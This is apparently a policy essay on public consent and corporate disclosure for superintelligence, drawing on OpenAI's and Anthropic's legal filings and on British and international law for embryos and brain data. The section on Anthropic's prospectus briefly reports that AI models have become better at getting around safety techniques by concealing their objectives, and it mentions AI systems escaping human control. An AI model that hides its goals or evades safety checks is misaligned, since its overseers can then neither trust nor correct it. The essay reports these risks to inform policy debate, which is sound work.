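Lord Markham told the House of Lords that he worried about the West developing superintelligence, but worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda developing it first. He argued that nuclear weapons spread even though they need huge plants that satellites can see, and that superintelligence would be easier to hide. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium was highly desirable but impossible while Trump is president.

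China is a more convincing competitor than al-Qaeda, which is not a convincing one because the leading AI companies spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres that are as hard to hide as an airport. If the United States alone stopped, Americans might get a superintelligence that neither they nor the Chinese public had agreed to, and Americans would have lost their influence over its design.

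Hunt replied that countries have signed treaties in worse times. He cited the nuclear agreement of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which more than 98% of the world's nations have ratified. He also noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had just said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. The Sanders-Casar bill would have American diplomats seek an international ban, but its domestic pause would not wait for one, and some in the technology industry object to that. Markham's objection is strongest against the bill's domestic pause and weaker against the Statement, which could as easily become a treaty as a national law.

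Even a good case for racing would rest on necessity. It might excuse a government for acting without consent, as a fire brigade may break down a door, but it would not show that anyone had agreed. Every competitor can also use the same argument. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises a plan that Alexander wants to keep available in case no global pause happens. Under this plan, the more careful companies would build dangerous AI as fast as possible and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin finds the plan thoughtful in tone but functionally the same as the nationalist version, because both reduce to "we are the good guys". A researcher in Beijing can make that claim too, and the farmer in Bolivia has not authorised either group to act.

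### People who do not exist yet

If humanity survives superintelligence, most of the people it would affect have not been born yet. They can't agree to it or refuse it, so a vote among the living may seem unable to provide the consent of those affected.

Future people cannot consent to superintelligence, but they cannot consent to any other long-lasting decision either, including a ban on it. Nobody born after 1900 agreed to the burning of coal in 1850, and nobody born in 2100 will have agreed to do without a cure for ageing. The legitimacy of such a choice must therefore depend on more than consent. The living have to act partly as trustees, like parents who look after a child's inheritance without being able to ask her what she will want at 40. A sensible trustee would not put the whole inheritance into one investment that can never be sold. By that standard, delaying superintelligence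 is better than giving up control to machines. Delay would leave the next generation poorer, perhaps much poorer, but able to choose differently, whereas giving up control would settle the matter for every later generation.

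## What companies must disclose about their long-term aims

People can accept or refuse a future only if they know that somebody is working towards it. In 2024 many Americans did not know that leading AI companies were trying to build superintelligence. They could have learned it from interviews and blog posts, but a chief executive can contradict an old blog post without legal consequence. A charter, a prospectus or an agreement with a regulator is better evidence of a company's aims, because somebody can sue the company over it. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have produced such documents since 2025.

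### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its 2018 Charter, a page of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and commits OpenAI to avoiding uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. The Charter doesn't mention brain interfaces, uploading or machine successors, or say who would be in charge once machines did most of the work. OpenAI could say it had benefited humanity whether people lived comfortably under governments they elected or machines ran everything and treated people well.

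In 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could intervene because the law makes a public official responsible for protecting the interests of a charity, which has no owners to do so. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity".

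Voters in Delaware, a state of about a million people, elected Jennings, but she was negotiating with OpenAI on behalf of the world's 8.3 billion people. The negotiation lasted a year, and the company changed its plan. This is still the closest thing to public authorisation in any of these companies' documents. However, Jennings was checking whether the new structure protected OpenAI's mission, and nobody had asked her to decide whether building AGI was a good mission.

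California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the most detailed terms. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI agreed that:

- the corporation would have exactly the same mission as the non-profit, publish the Charter, and report publicly at least once a year on its progress;
- the non-profit would appoint the corporation's directors, could remove them, and would have to approve any change to the mission in writing;
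- on safety and security, directors would consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests;
- a safety committee of the non-profit could halt the release of a model;
- the attorney general would get 21 days' notice before the non-profit consented to a change of mission or control, or to moving the headquarters out of California.

Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, so these promises have more legal force than a blog post. But the memorandum gives the attorney general only notice of a new mission, not a veto over it, although he keeps whatever other powers he has under charity law. The non-profit also keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up.

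According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control of OpenAI "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooked the board's removal of Altman in 2023, but Altman's quick return suggests that the board's legal power had little effect once staff and investors opposed it.

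The memorandum does not mention merging people with AI, uploading minds or machine successors. OpenAI announced its investment in Merge Labs 80 days after the memorandum's date. An investment of this kind is not among the events that require 21 days' notice, although OpenAI would have had to tell the attorney general before moving its head office to Texas.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, pricing 980 million of them at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must give investors a prospectus, and it may owe them damages if the prospectus contains a false statement or omits something the law requires.

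Most voters would probably like the future that Anthropic hopes for. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quotes the company's belief that AI could cure cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease, along with its warning of economic disruption "greater in magnitude" than earlier technologies caused. Anthropic also concedes that guarding against AI's harms to outsiders is partly in tension with a for-profit company's natural incentives.

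Anthropic's S-1 lists loss of control among its risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes warnings of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of AI systems that could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic tells investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It also reports that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes the company as admitting that it might notice a major acceleration in its own progress only afterwards.

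Readers disagree about how candid Anthropic's filing is. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, credits the company with "unusual zeal" because risks take up about 30% of the filing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger to sound like a normal company and mentions existential risk only briefly. Both can be right, because most of the risk discussion concerns ordinary business risks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan. Any investor would want to know about a risk of that size, though shareholder lawsuits would offer little remedy if it happened.

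Mowshowitz says the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, which I. J. Good expected to cause an intelligence explosion. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. So the company plans to win by handing AI research to machines, while treating loss of control of AI as an accident to prevent. On the day Anthropic set its share price, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint statement accusing it of racing to be the first to build what it warns could escape human control.

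Neither Turner's selection of quotations nor Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways includes anything about merging people with AI, uploading minds or welcoming machine successors. This is indirect evidence about a 240,000-word document, but Turner or Mowshowitz would probably have included a plan to upload people. Amodei made his remark about uploaded minds in a personal essay.

### Who can hold Anthropic to its purpose

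Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), its directors must balance this purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects.

Those people can't enforce the duty. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over it, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A translator who lost her job to Claude couldn't sue over the duty unless she owned that much Anthropic stock.

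When Anthropic explained why it had set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, it acknowledged that directors of a public benefit corporation may consider the public's interests but are not directly accountable to the public. The trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, elect a majority of its board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the company's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls it a "purpose trust" because its trustees must pursue a goal, whereas most trustees manage property for particular people.

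The trust's independence in practice is uncertain. Anthropic's seven co-founders control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz reports that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The trustees also elect their own successors. Three weeks before the prospectus came out, loops (2026) noted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the trust was not public.

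Anthropic's governance structure may produce wise decisions, and it protects the company's safety mission more than an ordinary charter would. But the founders, trustees, employees and large shareholders who can hold the company to its purpose do not answer to the public.

### SpaceX and the light of consciousness

SpaceX also sold shares to the public in 2026. *Making Life Multiplanetary*, an anonymous online summary of its prospectus, quotes the company's mission, which ends "to extend the light of consciousness to the stars". The mission mentions "life" and "consciousness" but not humans, so a galaxy of conscious machines would fulfil it.

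*SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026) reports that Elon Musk could be paid a billion shares, worth $135 billion at the offer price, if SpaceX reaches certain market values and establishes a "human colony". This gives him a very large financial incentive to keep at least some humans alive, but it does not require him to leave them in charge.

SpaceX was more restrained in the risk section of its filing than Musk is in public, where he has posted about humanity as a bootloader for superintelligence. According to Wang (2026), reporting for Reuters, the company warned investors that AI data centres in orbit and settlements on the Moon and Mars depended on unproven technology and might never be commercially viable. The AI risks that Swift (2026) picks out in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* are legal and regulatory ones around xAI's chatbot, Grok.

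But an investor might reasonably care about those posts. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025, and the unit containing xAI and the social network X took in only $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) argues that the share sale depended much more on expectations of growth and deference to Musk than on the existing business. If people are buying shares in Musk's vision of the future, it matters to them whether that vision leaves humans in control.

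Hardly anyone could hold Musk to SpaceX's mission. According to the company's amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, he can elect a majority of the board and decide matters that need shareholders' approval. As an ordinary company, SpaceX has no statutory duty to balance profit against a public benefit. xAI had that duty as a public benefit corporation, but it gave up that status in 2024. Shareholders can sue over a false statement of fact, but a court is unlikely to rule on whether SpaceX has fulfilled its mission of extending the light of consciousness.

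### What the rules ask for

Disclosure rules developed in response to particular dangers, such as investor fraud and unsafe products, and none was written with a posthuman future in mind.

| Rule | What the company must disclose | Who can enforce it | Does it cover ultimate aims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Its business, finances, leaders and main risks | The Securities and Exchange Commission; investors | Only if they matter to investors |
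| Delaware law on public benefit corporations | A stated public benefit, and a report to shareholders at least every two years on promoting it | Shareholders with a large enough holding | In very general terms |
| OpenAI's memorandum with California | Its mission, the Charter and yearly progress reports | California's attorney general | In very general terms |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | How it manages catastrophic risks, and the intended uses of each new frontier model | California's attorney general | No |
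| EU AI Act (2024) | Technical documentation and a summary of training data; for the most powerful models, also serious incidents | The European Commission | No |

Securities law depends on materiality. The US Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would very likely consider it important. A fund that plans to sell its shares in 2030 has little financial reason to care who runs the world in 2060. A company could therefore pursue a distant aim that appalled most citizens without treating it as material, although the aim would become material once the company spent a tenth of its budget on it.

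SB 53 covers the largest developers of the most advanced models. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid materially false statements about such risks, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An AI that escapes its developer's control can meet this definition. But the comfortable "handover" that Teslo heard about in San Francisco might fall outside it, because it might never involve an incident.

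The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader because it includes serious harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Under an official code of practice, developers of the most powerful models should assess the risk of losing control of them. However, much of the documentation goes to regulators and not to the public. Both laws require developers to describe what a model is for, but not what kind of world they hope to create by building better and better models.

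In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic and other safety advocates had focused on transparency legislation and similar measures because nothing more had seemed possible, but that these measures were "not enough".

### A published statement of aims

Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, wants Anthropic to file a "Public Risk Statement" in addition to its prospectus, describing how its products could harm people who do not own shares. He and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks that identifies who was harmed. When he compared the register with the prospectus, he found that Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once and never mentioned the loss of human skills. Delaware already requires public benefit corporations to report on how they have served the people they affect, but Chakravorti notes that Anthropic's disclosures describe its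 efforts rather than its results.

His proposal concerns the effects of a company's products. A statement of aims would cover its purposes, and it would work better as a short questionnaire than as an essay. Large AI developers could have to state whether they fund, or plan within five years to fund, work intended to:

1. enhance the brains of healthy people;
2. copy or upload a human mind;
3. give an AI authority over people that they could not take back.

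A company that answered yes would also state how much it was spending on that aim. OpenAI would have to answer yes to the first question because Merge Labs openly has enhancement as a long-term aim. A maker of accounting software could answer no to all three questions.

Congress could have the Securities and Exchange Commission enforce this for listed companies and another regulator enforce it for private ones. A false answer would be easier to prove than it sounds, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that even a statement of opinion in a share offering can be false if the speaker does not believe it. A denial would therefore be risky for a company whose board minutes contradicted it.

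Companies would still find ways around the questions. A company could truthfully answer that it has no current plans, then approve some at its next board meeting. A founder could also keep the controversial work in a separate firm that he owned and that was too small for the law to cover. The third question leaves room for argument, because a company can always claim that people will be able to take the authority back.

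### A register of leaders' interests

Leaders of AI companies would find it harder to conceal their long-term aims by pursuing them through a separate firm if they had to list their outside interests. Members of the British Parliament already list theirs in a public register. A similar register for AI leaders could include shares, board seats, loans and large donations in fields such as brain interfaces, embryo selection and mind uploading.

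Under American securities law, a listed company must disclose a deal worth more than $120,000 in which one of its directors or senior executives has a material interest. But the rule generally exempts someone whose only interest in the other company is a seat on its board, a stake below 10%, or both. If Altman sits on Merge Labs' board and owns no shares in it, as his spokesman has said, the exemption might cover him even after OpenAI is listed. The exemption makes sense in a rule meant to protect investors from self-dealing, but it makes the rule less useful for discovering who is promoting a particular future, since a person can do that without owning anything.

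The Commission could enforce a wider register for listed companies by checking it against corporate records. Leaders could evade it by investing through relatives, trusts or friends, so the register would have to cover at least relatives and trusts. It should leave out private choices. A chief executive who arranges for a company to preserve his brain after death is making a decision about his own body, and the public has no more claim to know about it than about his other medical plans.

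### Notice when a purpose changes

Anthropic has already changed its stated purpose once. According to Willison (2026), its 2021 certificate of incorporation committed it to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit. A suspicious reader could take "technological improvement of humanity" to mean human enhancement, though the drafters more likely meant better medicine and education. The new wording is vaguer and probably appeals less to transhumanists.

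The change was on record in Delaware, but the programmer Simon Willison learned of it from copies that a private researcher obtained and shared online. Requiring a company to announce such a change, with the old and new wording side by side, would cost it almost nothing. California's agreement with OpenAI already requires the company to notify the attorney general, and a legislature could require every large AI developer to notify the public as well. The attorney general could ask a court to suspend a change that a company failed to announce.

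A company can avoid the duty to give notice by changing what it does without changing its stated mission. OpenAI funded a brain-interface company while its mission statement stayed the same. The word "humanity" makes this especially easy, because someone who believes that uploads would be human can promise to benefit humanity while planning for a world without human bodies. The duty would therefore also have to cover new activities, such as a first investment in any of the work listed in the questionnaire.

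### Public representatives on boards

People who learn of a company's decisions through disclosure could also help make them if they had seats on the board. German law offers a model for representing interests other than shareholders'. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, the workforce fills half the seats on the supervisory board, although shareholders can in effect choose the chair, who breaks ties. A legislature could reserve board seats at large AI companies for directors whom it appoints or citizens elect, and courts could set aside decisions that a board made without them.

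The record of similar arrangements is discouraging. Fortune (2026) reports on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School about for-profit companies whose guardians can override investors to protect a mission. Only three companies have tried this, Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ben & Jerry's ended up accusing its parent company, Unilever, of dismissing the ice-cream maker's chief executive for supporting its political activism, and OpenAI had a governance crisis in 2023. Three cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but in these two the guardians had legal rights while somebody else controlled the money or had the staff's loyalty.

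A guardian can also be weakened in less visible ways. In October 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust was entitled to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, but one of those seats was vacant, which left the trust without a majority. According to loops, the chief executive broke ties, so Amodei would have decided any matter on which the trust's three directors disagreed with the other three. Managers can also keep public directors uninformed or move important decisions to a committee. OpenAI's agreement partly addresses this. The chair of the safety committee may attend every meeting of the corporation's board and must receive the information that its directors get.

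Even well-informed public directors would need to be accountable to someone. A director appointed by Congress might represent Americans fairly well, but a farmer in Bolivia would have no more influence over her than over Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

### Conscience, speech and evasion

Forcing people to reveal their beliefs about humanity's future looks like an attack on freedom of conscience. A law that required AI executives to declare whether they were successionists would repeat the mistake the University of California made in 1950, when it dismissed 31 professors who refused to sign an anti-communist oath. Few people now think the dismissals made anyone safer. The law would also work badly, because it would identify only the successionists who answered honestly. The questionnaire avoids most of this problem because it asks a company about its projects and budgets.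 An engineer who believed that machines should replace humans would not have to disclose that belief.

In the United States, the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts readily uphold rules that require purely factual, uncontroversial information about a product, such as its ingredients, but they are much more suspicious of rules that make a company state its views. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that would have made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation, because this forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. A requirement that AI companies describe the future they are working towards could easily fail for the same reason. A requirement to report how much they spent on brain interfaces last year has a better chance, although a judge might still ask what harm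 the disclosure would prevent.

Asking only about budgets is also the best answer to the complaint that companies would produce only bland wording. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX all have missions that a public relations department could defend before almost any audience, but a budget is much harder to make bland. Regulators would miss any aim on which a company was not yet spending money, although such an aim would not yet be affecting anyone.

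Readers could still use the answers unfairly. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models, and only one funds research on uploading. Newspapers might attack that company and ignore the other. Safety regulators should treat the two companies alike, and SB 53 lets them do so because its requirements don't depend on motives. Investors and voters are entitled to consider motives too, since a company's plans are some guide to what it will do when no rule applies.

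Disclosure can also penalise candid companies. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti reports, and the Center for AI Safety's coalition built its case on the company's own warnings. A rival that had published nothing would have given its critics less to quote. Voluntary statements of aims would penalise candour in the same way, and the companies with the most unpopular plans would be the least likely to make them. If every large developer had to answer the same questions, an honest company would at least not be the only one with awkward answers on record.

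## How laws on embryos and brain data handle changes to human beings

Disclosure can tell people what a company is planning, but it gives them no way to approve or reject the plan. British law on embryos does provide one. In February 2015, after four years of reviews and consultations, Parliament voted to let doctors create babies with DNA from three people. A regulator now approves each patient separately. Dozens of countries forbid editing the genes of a future child. Laws on brain data are newer and cover less.

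### DNA from three people

Mitochondria are small structures that supply a cell with energy. They carry 37 genes of their own, compared with about 21,000 in the cell's nucleus, and children inherit them only from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause blindness, heart failure or early death, and there is no cure. Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease*, describe how a clinic in Newcastle replaces nearly all of a mother's mitochondria with a donor's:

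1. Doctors fertilise one egg from the patient and one from the donor.
2. Eight to 13 hours later, they take the nuclear DNA out of the donor's egg.
3. They move the nuclear DNA from the patient's egg into the donor's.
4. If the embryo develops well, they transfer it to the patient's womb.

The child gets her nuclear DNA from her parents and almost all her mitochondria from the donor. If she has children, she will pass the donor's mitochondria on to them, so the change is heritable.

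The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) regulates all British treatment and research that uses human embryos. *Sharpening the cutting edge* (Haimes and Taylor, 2017) recounts that Parliament amended the law in 2008 so that ministers could propose rules allowing this kind of treatment, subject to the approval of both Houses. Parliament therefore chose how the decision would be made years before anyone knew whether the treatment would work. In 2010 the HFEA and the Newcastle scientists asked the government to start that procedure.

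### Ethics, public opinion and safety

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, reviewed the ethics of the treatment in *Novel techniques for the prevention of mitochondrial DNA disorders* (2012). The council concluded that families could ethically use the treatment if research proved it safe and effective and they received enough information and support. It also recommended a register that would let researchers follow the results for decades.

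The HFEA then ran a public dialogue, which Humphris-Bach (2015), in *Public dialogue*, describes. It had five parts:

| Method | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops in Newcastle, Cardiff and London, meeting twice | 30 people from varied backgrounds | Mixed, but more for than against |
| Face-to-face survey | Almost 1,000 people | More than half positive |
| Two open meetings | 92 people | Mixed, but more for than against |
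| Patient group | 6 people affected by mitochondrial disease | Wanted families to have the choice |
| Open questionnaire | 1,836 responses | Slightly more against than for |

In March 2013 the HFEA announced that it had found "broad public support". Cussins and Shanks (2013), in *Broad Public Support for "3-Parent Babies" and Crossing the Human Germline?*, objected that the largest part of the exercise had found more opposition than support. On the questionnaire's main question, 502 responses called the treatment unacceptable and 455 accepted it, 106 of them with reservations. About 300 of another 503 letters and emails also opposed it. Cussins and Shanks call this a majority, which slightly overstates the result, because the 502 were 52% of those who clearly took a side but only 41% of the 1,235 people who answered the question.

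An open questionnaire measures public opinion poorly because the people who answer it already care about the issue, so the HFEA had good reason to give the survey more weight. The critics' other complaints are harder to dismiss. The survey asked general questions about medical research before the ethically difficult ones, which could have put people in a favourable mood. The organisers also dropped a study, which they thought only marginally relevant, from the later discussion groups after it had worried earlier participants.

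In *Decision to allow human genetic manipulation is not supported by the public*, Human Genetics Alert, which campaigns against altering human genes, complains that the HFEA's website followed every ethical objection with a rebuttal beginning "However, others argue". The group also accuses the HFEA of always doing what scientists ask. This second accusation is unfair, because in 2003, after a consultation in which most people were opposed, the HFEA advised against letting parents choose a baby's sex for non-medical reasons. Parliament later banned the practice.

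Watermeyer and Rowe, whom the organisers commissioned, were more favourable in *Evaluation of the project* (2013), judging the workshops highly successful. They counted about 30 people in each city, not 30 in all. They thought the survey questions could have been more precise and better ordered. In Cardiff they found some apathy, because participants doubted that their views would affect policy.

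The most damaging criticism is that the organisers left out an existing alternative. A woman with faulty mitochondria could already have a healthy baby by using a donor's whole egg, although the child would not be genetically hers. Haimes and Taylor found that the HFEA did not mention this option when it advised the government on the results. People therefore told the HFEA whether they would allow a new treatment without having to consider whether a genetic connection was worth the extra risk. Altman's 2017 case for merging with AI has the same weakness, since it leaves out the option of building less dangerous machines.

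A panel of scientists reviewed the safety evidence in 2011, 2013 and 2014. According to the HFEA's *Third scientific review* (2014), the panel looked at unpublished data as well as published papers. Each time it concluded that the evidence did not suggest the techniques were unsafe. That is weaker than finding them safe, and the panel admitted that research can never answer every question before the first patient is treated. Haimes and Taylor reply that the panel should have demanded stronger evidence, because egg donation was available and any mistake could pass to later generations.

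### The votes in Parliament

The government decided in June 2013 to go ahead and consulted on draft rules the following year. *Serious mitochondrial disease*, its summary of the 1,857 responses, reports that most people who commented on the detailed questions were positive. But four out of five respondents had only said whether they supported or opposed the whole idea. The favourable majority was therefore a majority of about 370 people, though a reader could easily mistake it for a majority of all respondents.

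The government also defined "genetic modification" as changes to nuclear DNA only, so ministers could say that the treatment was heritable without calling it genetic modification.

The Commons Science and Technology Committee heard evidence in October 2014 and then urged the government to proceed, according to the minister's account in Parallel Parliament (2014). Ministers put the rules before Parliament that December. Members could accept or reject the rules but not amend them.

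The House of Commons approved the rules on mitochondrial donation on 3 February 2015 by 382 votes to 128 (UK Parliament, *Commons debate statutory instrument on mitochondrial donation*, 2015). It was a free vote, meaning that the parties did not tell their MPs how to vote (Society of Biology, *Society supports vote to introduce mitochondrial DNA transfer*, 2015). Although a Conservative-led government had proposed the rules, 81 Conservatives voted against them (ITV, *Tories make up two-thirds of MPs who voted against IVF change*, 2015). Three weeks later, the House of Lords defeated an attempt to block the rules by 280 votes to 48 (UK Parliament, *Lords discusses mitochondrial donation*, 2015).

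Dimond and Stephens (2023), in *Science and democracy on stage at the Science and Technology Select Committee*, analyse the October hearing as a kind of theatre. In their account, British authorities give opponents of an embryo technique a respectful hearing, treat them as a minority, and then usually permit the technique under strict licensing.

This is a fair description, but losing after a hearing does not prove that the hearing was a sham, and opponents did win on sex selection. The decision's legitimacy also didn't depend entirely on the consultations, which only supplied evidence to the members of Parliament who decided. The best reason to take the complaints seriously is that a skewed consultation could have misled those members. But 128 of them heard the case and voted no, and British voters could remove any member of the Commons at a general election three months later.

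### One patient at a time

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Draft regulations on mitochondrial replacement techniques echo Council* explains that clinics could use these techniques to combine people's DNA only to avoid mitochondrial disease, and that any other technique would need new rules and another vote.

According to BioEdge, the HFEA must license a clinic, after examining its staff and equipment, and then approve each patient separately. It granted the first licence to Newcastle in 2017. Newcastle was still the only licensed clinic when the HFEA had approved 32 patients, according to Progress Educational Trust, a fertility and genetics charity. By July 2025 the HFEA had approved 35 patients, all of whom had a very high risk of passing on serious disease and no other way to have a healthy child who was genetically their own.

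That month Hyslop and colleagues reported the results. Twenty-two patients had their eggs fertilised, and the treatment produced eight babies and one continuing pregnancy. Blood tests found that faulty DNA from the mother made up 0% to 16% of the babies' mitochondrial DNA. All eight were healthy at birth and developing normally, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Healthy children born after mitochondrial donation in the UK*. Three later had health problems that did not seem to come from the procedure, and doctors treated them successfully.

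Eight babies in ten years is far fewer than supporters had led people to expect. Editorji's *UK achieves 8 healthy births with mitochondrial donation* contrasts the number with an early projection of 150 births a year and says officials should have managed expectations better. Parliament may have mistaken a small benefit for a large one. But the slow pace meant the regulator could have stopped after a handful of births if the first babies had shown a problem seen in the laboratory, where the mother's mitochondria had sometimes multiplied until they took over a line of embryonic cells.

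Some clinics abroad work without these limits. *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (刘, 2026) summarises a *Nature* investigation that found clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas selling the same technique to women who have no mitochondrial disease. The clinics claim that it rejuvenates older eggs, and one in Kyiv offers packages from $7,400. The evidence is very thin. A 2023 study had no comparison group and only 25 participants, six of whom had babies. Some children may already have been born this way without anyone following their health. Newcastle could not legally sell this service, no matter how many customers wanted it.

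Even this careful procedure authorised something partly irreversible. If Parliament repealed the rules on mitochondrial donation next year, the donor's mitochondria would remain in the children already born and could pass to their daughters' future children. The change affected very few people and was meant to leave them healthy and otherwise like anyone else.

### Editing genes that children inherit

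Heritable genome editing alters the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that the resulting child and that child's descendants carry the change. It could affect any of the 21,000 genes in the nucleus, including those that influence height or intelligence. The chair of the Nuffield working group thought the debate over such changes would be "far tougher, far more complicated", according to Progress Educational Trust's *Mitochondria in the media*. Britain's 2015 rules do not permit such editing.

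The main treaty on the subject is the Oviedo Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1997. About 30 countries have ratified it, but Britain has never signed it. Article 13 allows people to modify the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. A Council of Europe committee re-examined this article after new editing tools appeared and decided in 2021 that the conditions for changing it were not met. Article 28 requires countries that ratify the treaty to ensure public discussion of the basic questions that biology and medicine raise.

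In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the CCR5 gene to make them resistant to HIV, which their father had. This was a poor reason to take the risk, because doctors could already prevent a father from passing HIV to his child by washing his sperm. The parents had signed consent forms, but the forms described the project as AIDS vaccine development. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen found that He and his colleagues had forged an ethics approval, and sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

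The prosecutors had to use a general law against unlicensed medicine because China had rules against implanting edited embryos but had not made it a specific crime. It did so in 2021, with a maximum sentence of seven years. In 2023 the organisers of an international summit on genome editing said that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". The response to He was mostly to strengthen existing prohibitions, and few governments asked their citizens whether they agreed.

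Several companies now hope that the prohibitions will end. 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, says that Preventive, a start-up in San Francisco, raised nearly $30 million. Its investors include Sam Altman and his husband, as well as Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Nucleus Genomics, backed by Peter Thiel's firm Founders Fund, is paying for academic research on heritable editing and eventually wants to sell the technology. Two other companies, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics, closed within about a year of each other without announcing any scientific breakthrough. One ran out of money, and the founders of the other quarrelled. Cathy Tie, one of those founders, started another embryo-editing company, Origin Genomics, in March 2026.

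The companies say their first aim is to prevent disease. Origin wants to prove that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026). Some supporters of the technology also hope to raise intelligence, which would be human enhancement. Neither aim is posthumanist by itself, and research on embryos in a dish does not change any person.

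American law stops the companies before they can begin a clinical trial. Since December 2015, Congress has attached a condition to the Food and Drug Administration's budget that bars the agency from acknowledging any application for a trial that uses embryos with heritable modifications. The condition also prevents American clinics from legally offering mitochondrial donation. Elected legislators renew it, so it has some democratic authority, but a company with good evidence has nowhere to submit it, and the public never gets to judge a particular proposal. In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

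There is a respectable medical case for allowing applications to edit embryos. Most couples at risk of having a child with a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. In rare cases, such as when both parents have the same recessive disease, every embryo will have the disease, and editing might be the only way for them to have a healthy child related to both of them. A ban denies them this even if editing becomes safe. The British approach of 2008, which kept the ban but specified how Parliament could lift it for one medical purpose, seems better than a ban with no procedure for seeking an exception. The case for editing to raise intelligence is weaker, because the benefit to the child is less certain and other parents would feel pressure to do the same.

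### Brain data in Chile

Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to require that science and technology serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. The amendment also directs the legislature to regulate the use of technology on people, with special protection for brain activity and the information obtained from it. Supporters call such protections neurorights.

Guido Girardi, who had promoted the amendment as a senator, soon tested it in court by suing the American company Emotiv. He had bought its Insight headset, which detects electrical activity through the scalp. Emotiv stored his recordings on its own servers, and he could not export them without paying to upgrade his account. The company replied that he had accepted its terms and that it used the data for research only after anonymizing it.

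The Supreme Court ruled for Girardi in August 2023. It held that a company needs a person's specific consent before using such data for research, and that agreeing to general terms was not enough. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told Chile's health and customs authorities to check whether the headset complied with the law.

The ruling is useful because it deals with the standard excuse that users agreed to the terms and conditions. If part of a merged mind ran on a company's computers, a court following the same reasoning would not let the company use the owner's thoughts however it liked just because she had accepted the terms. California and Colorado also added brain data to their privacy laws in 2024.

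But the case was about one man's recordings from a consumer gadget, and he was a politician who had helped write the rule. Most customers would not take a headset company to the Supreme Court. The detailed legislation the amendment called for was still unfinished when the court ruled. More importantly, privacy law controls what happens to the data after someone puts on the device. A country could protect every brain recording and still have no way to decide whether employers may prefer workers with implants.

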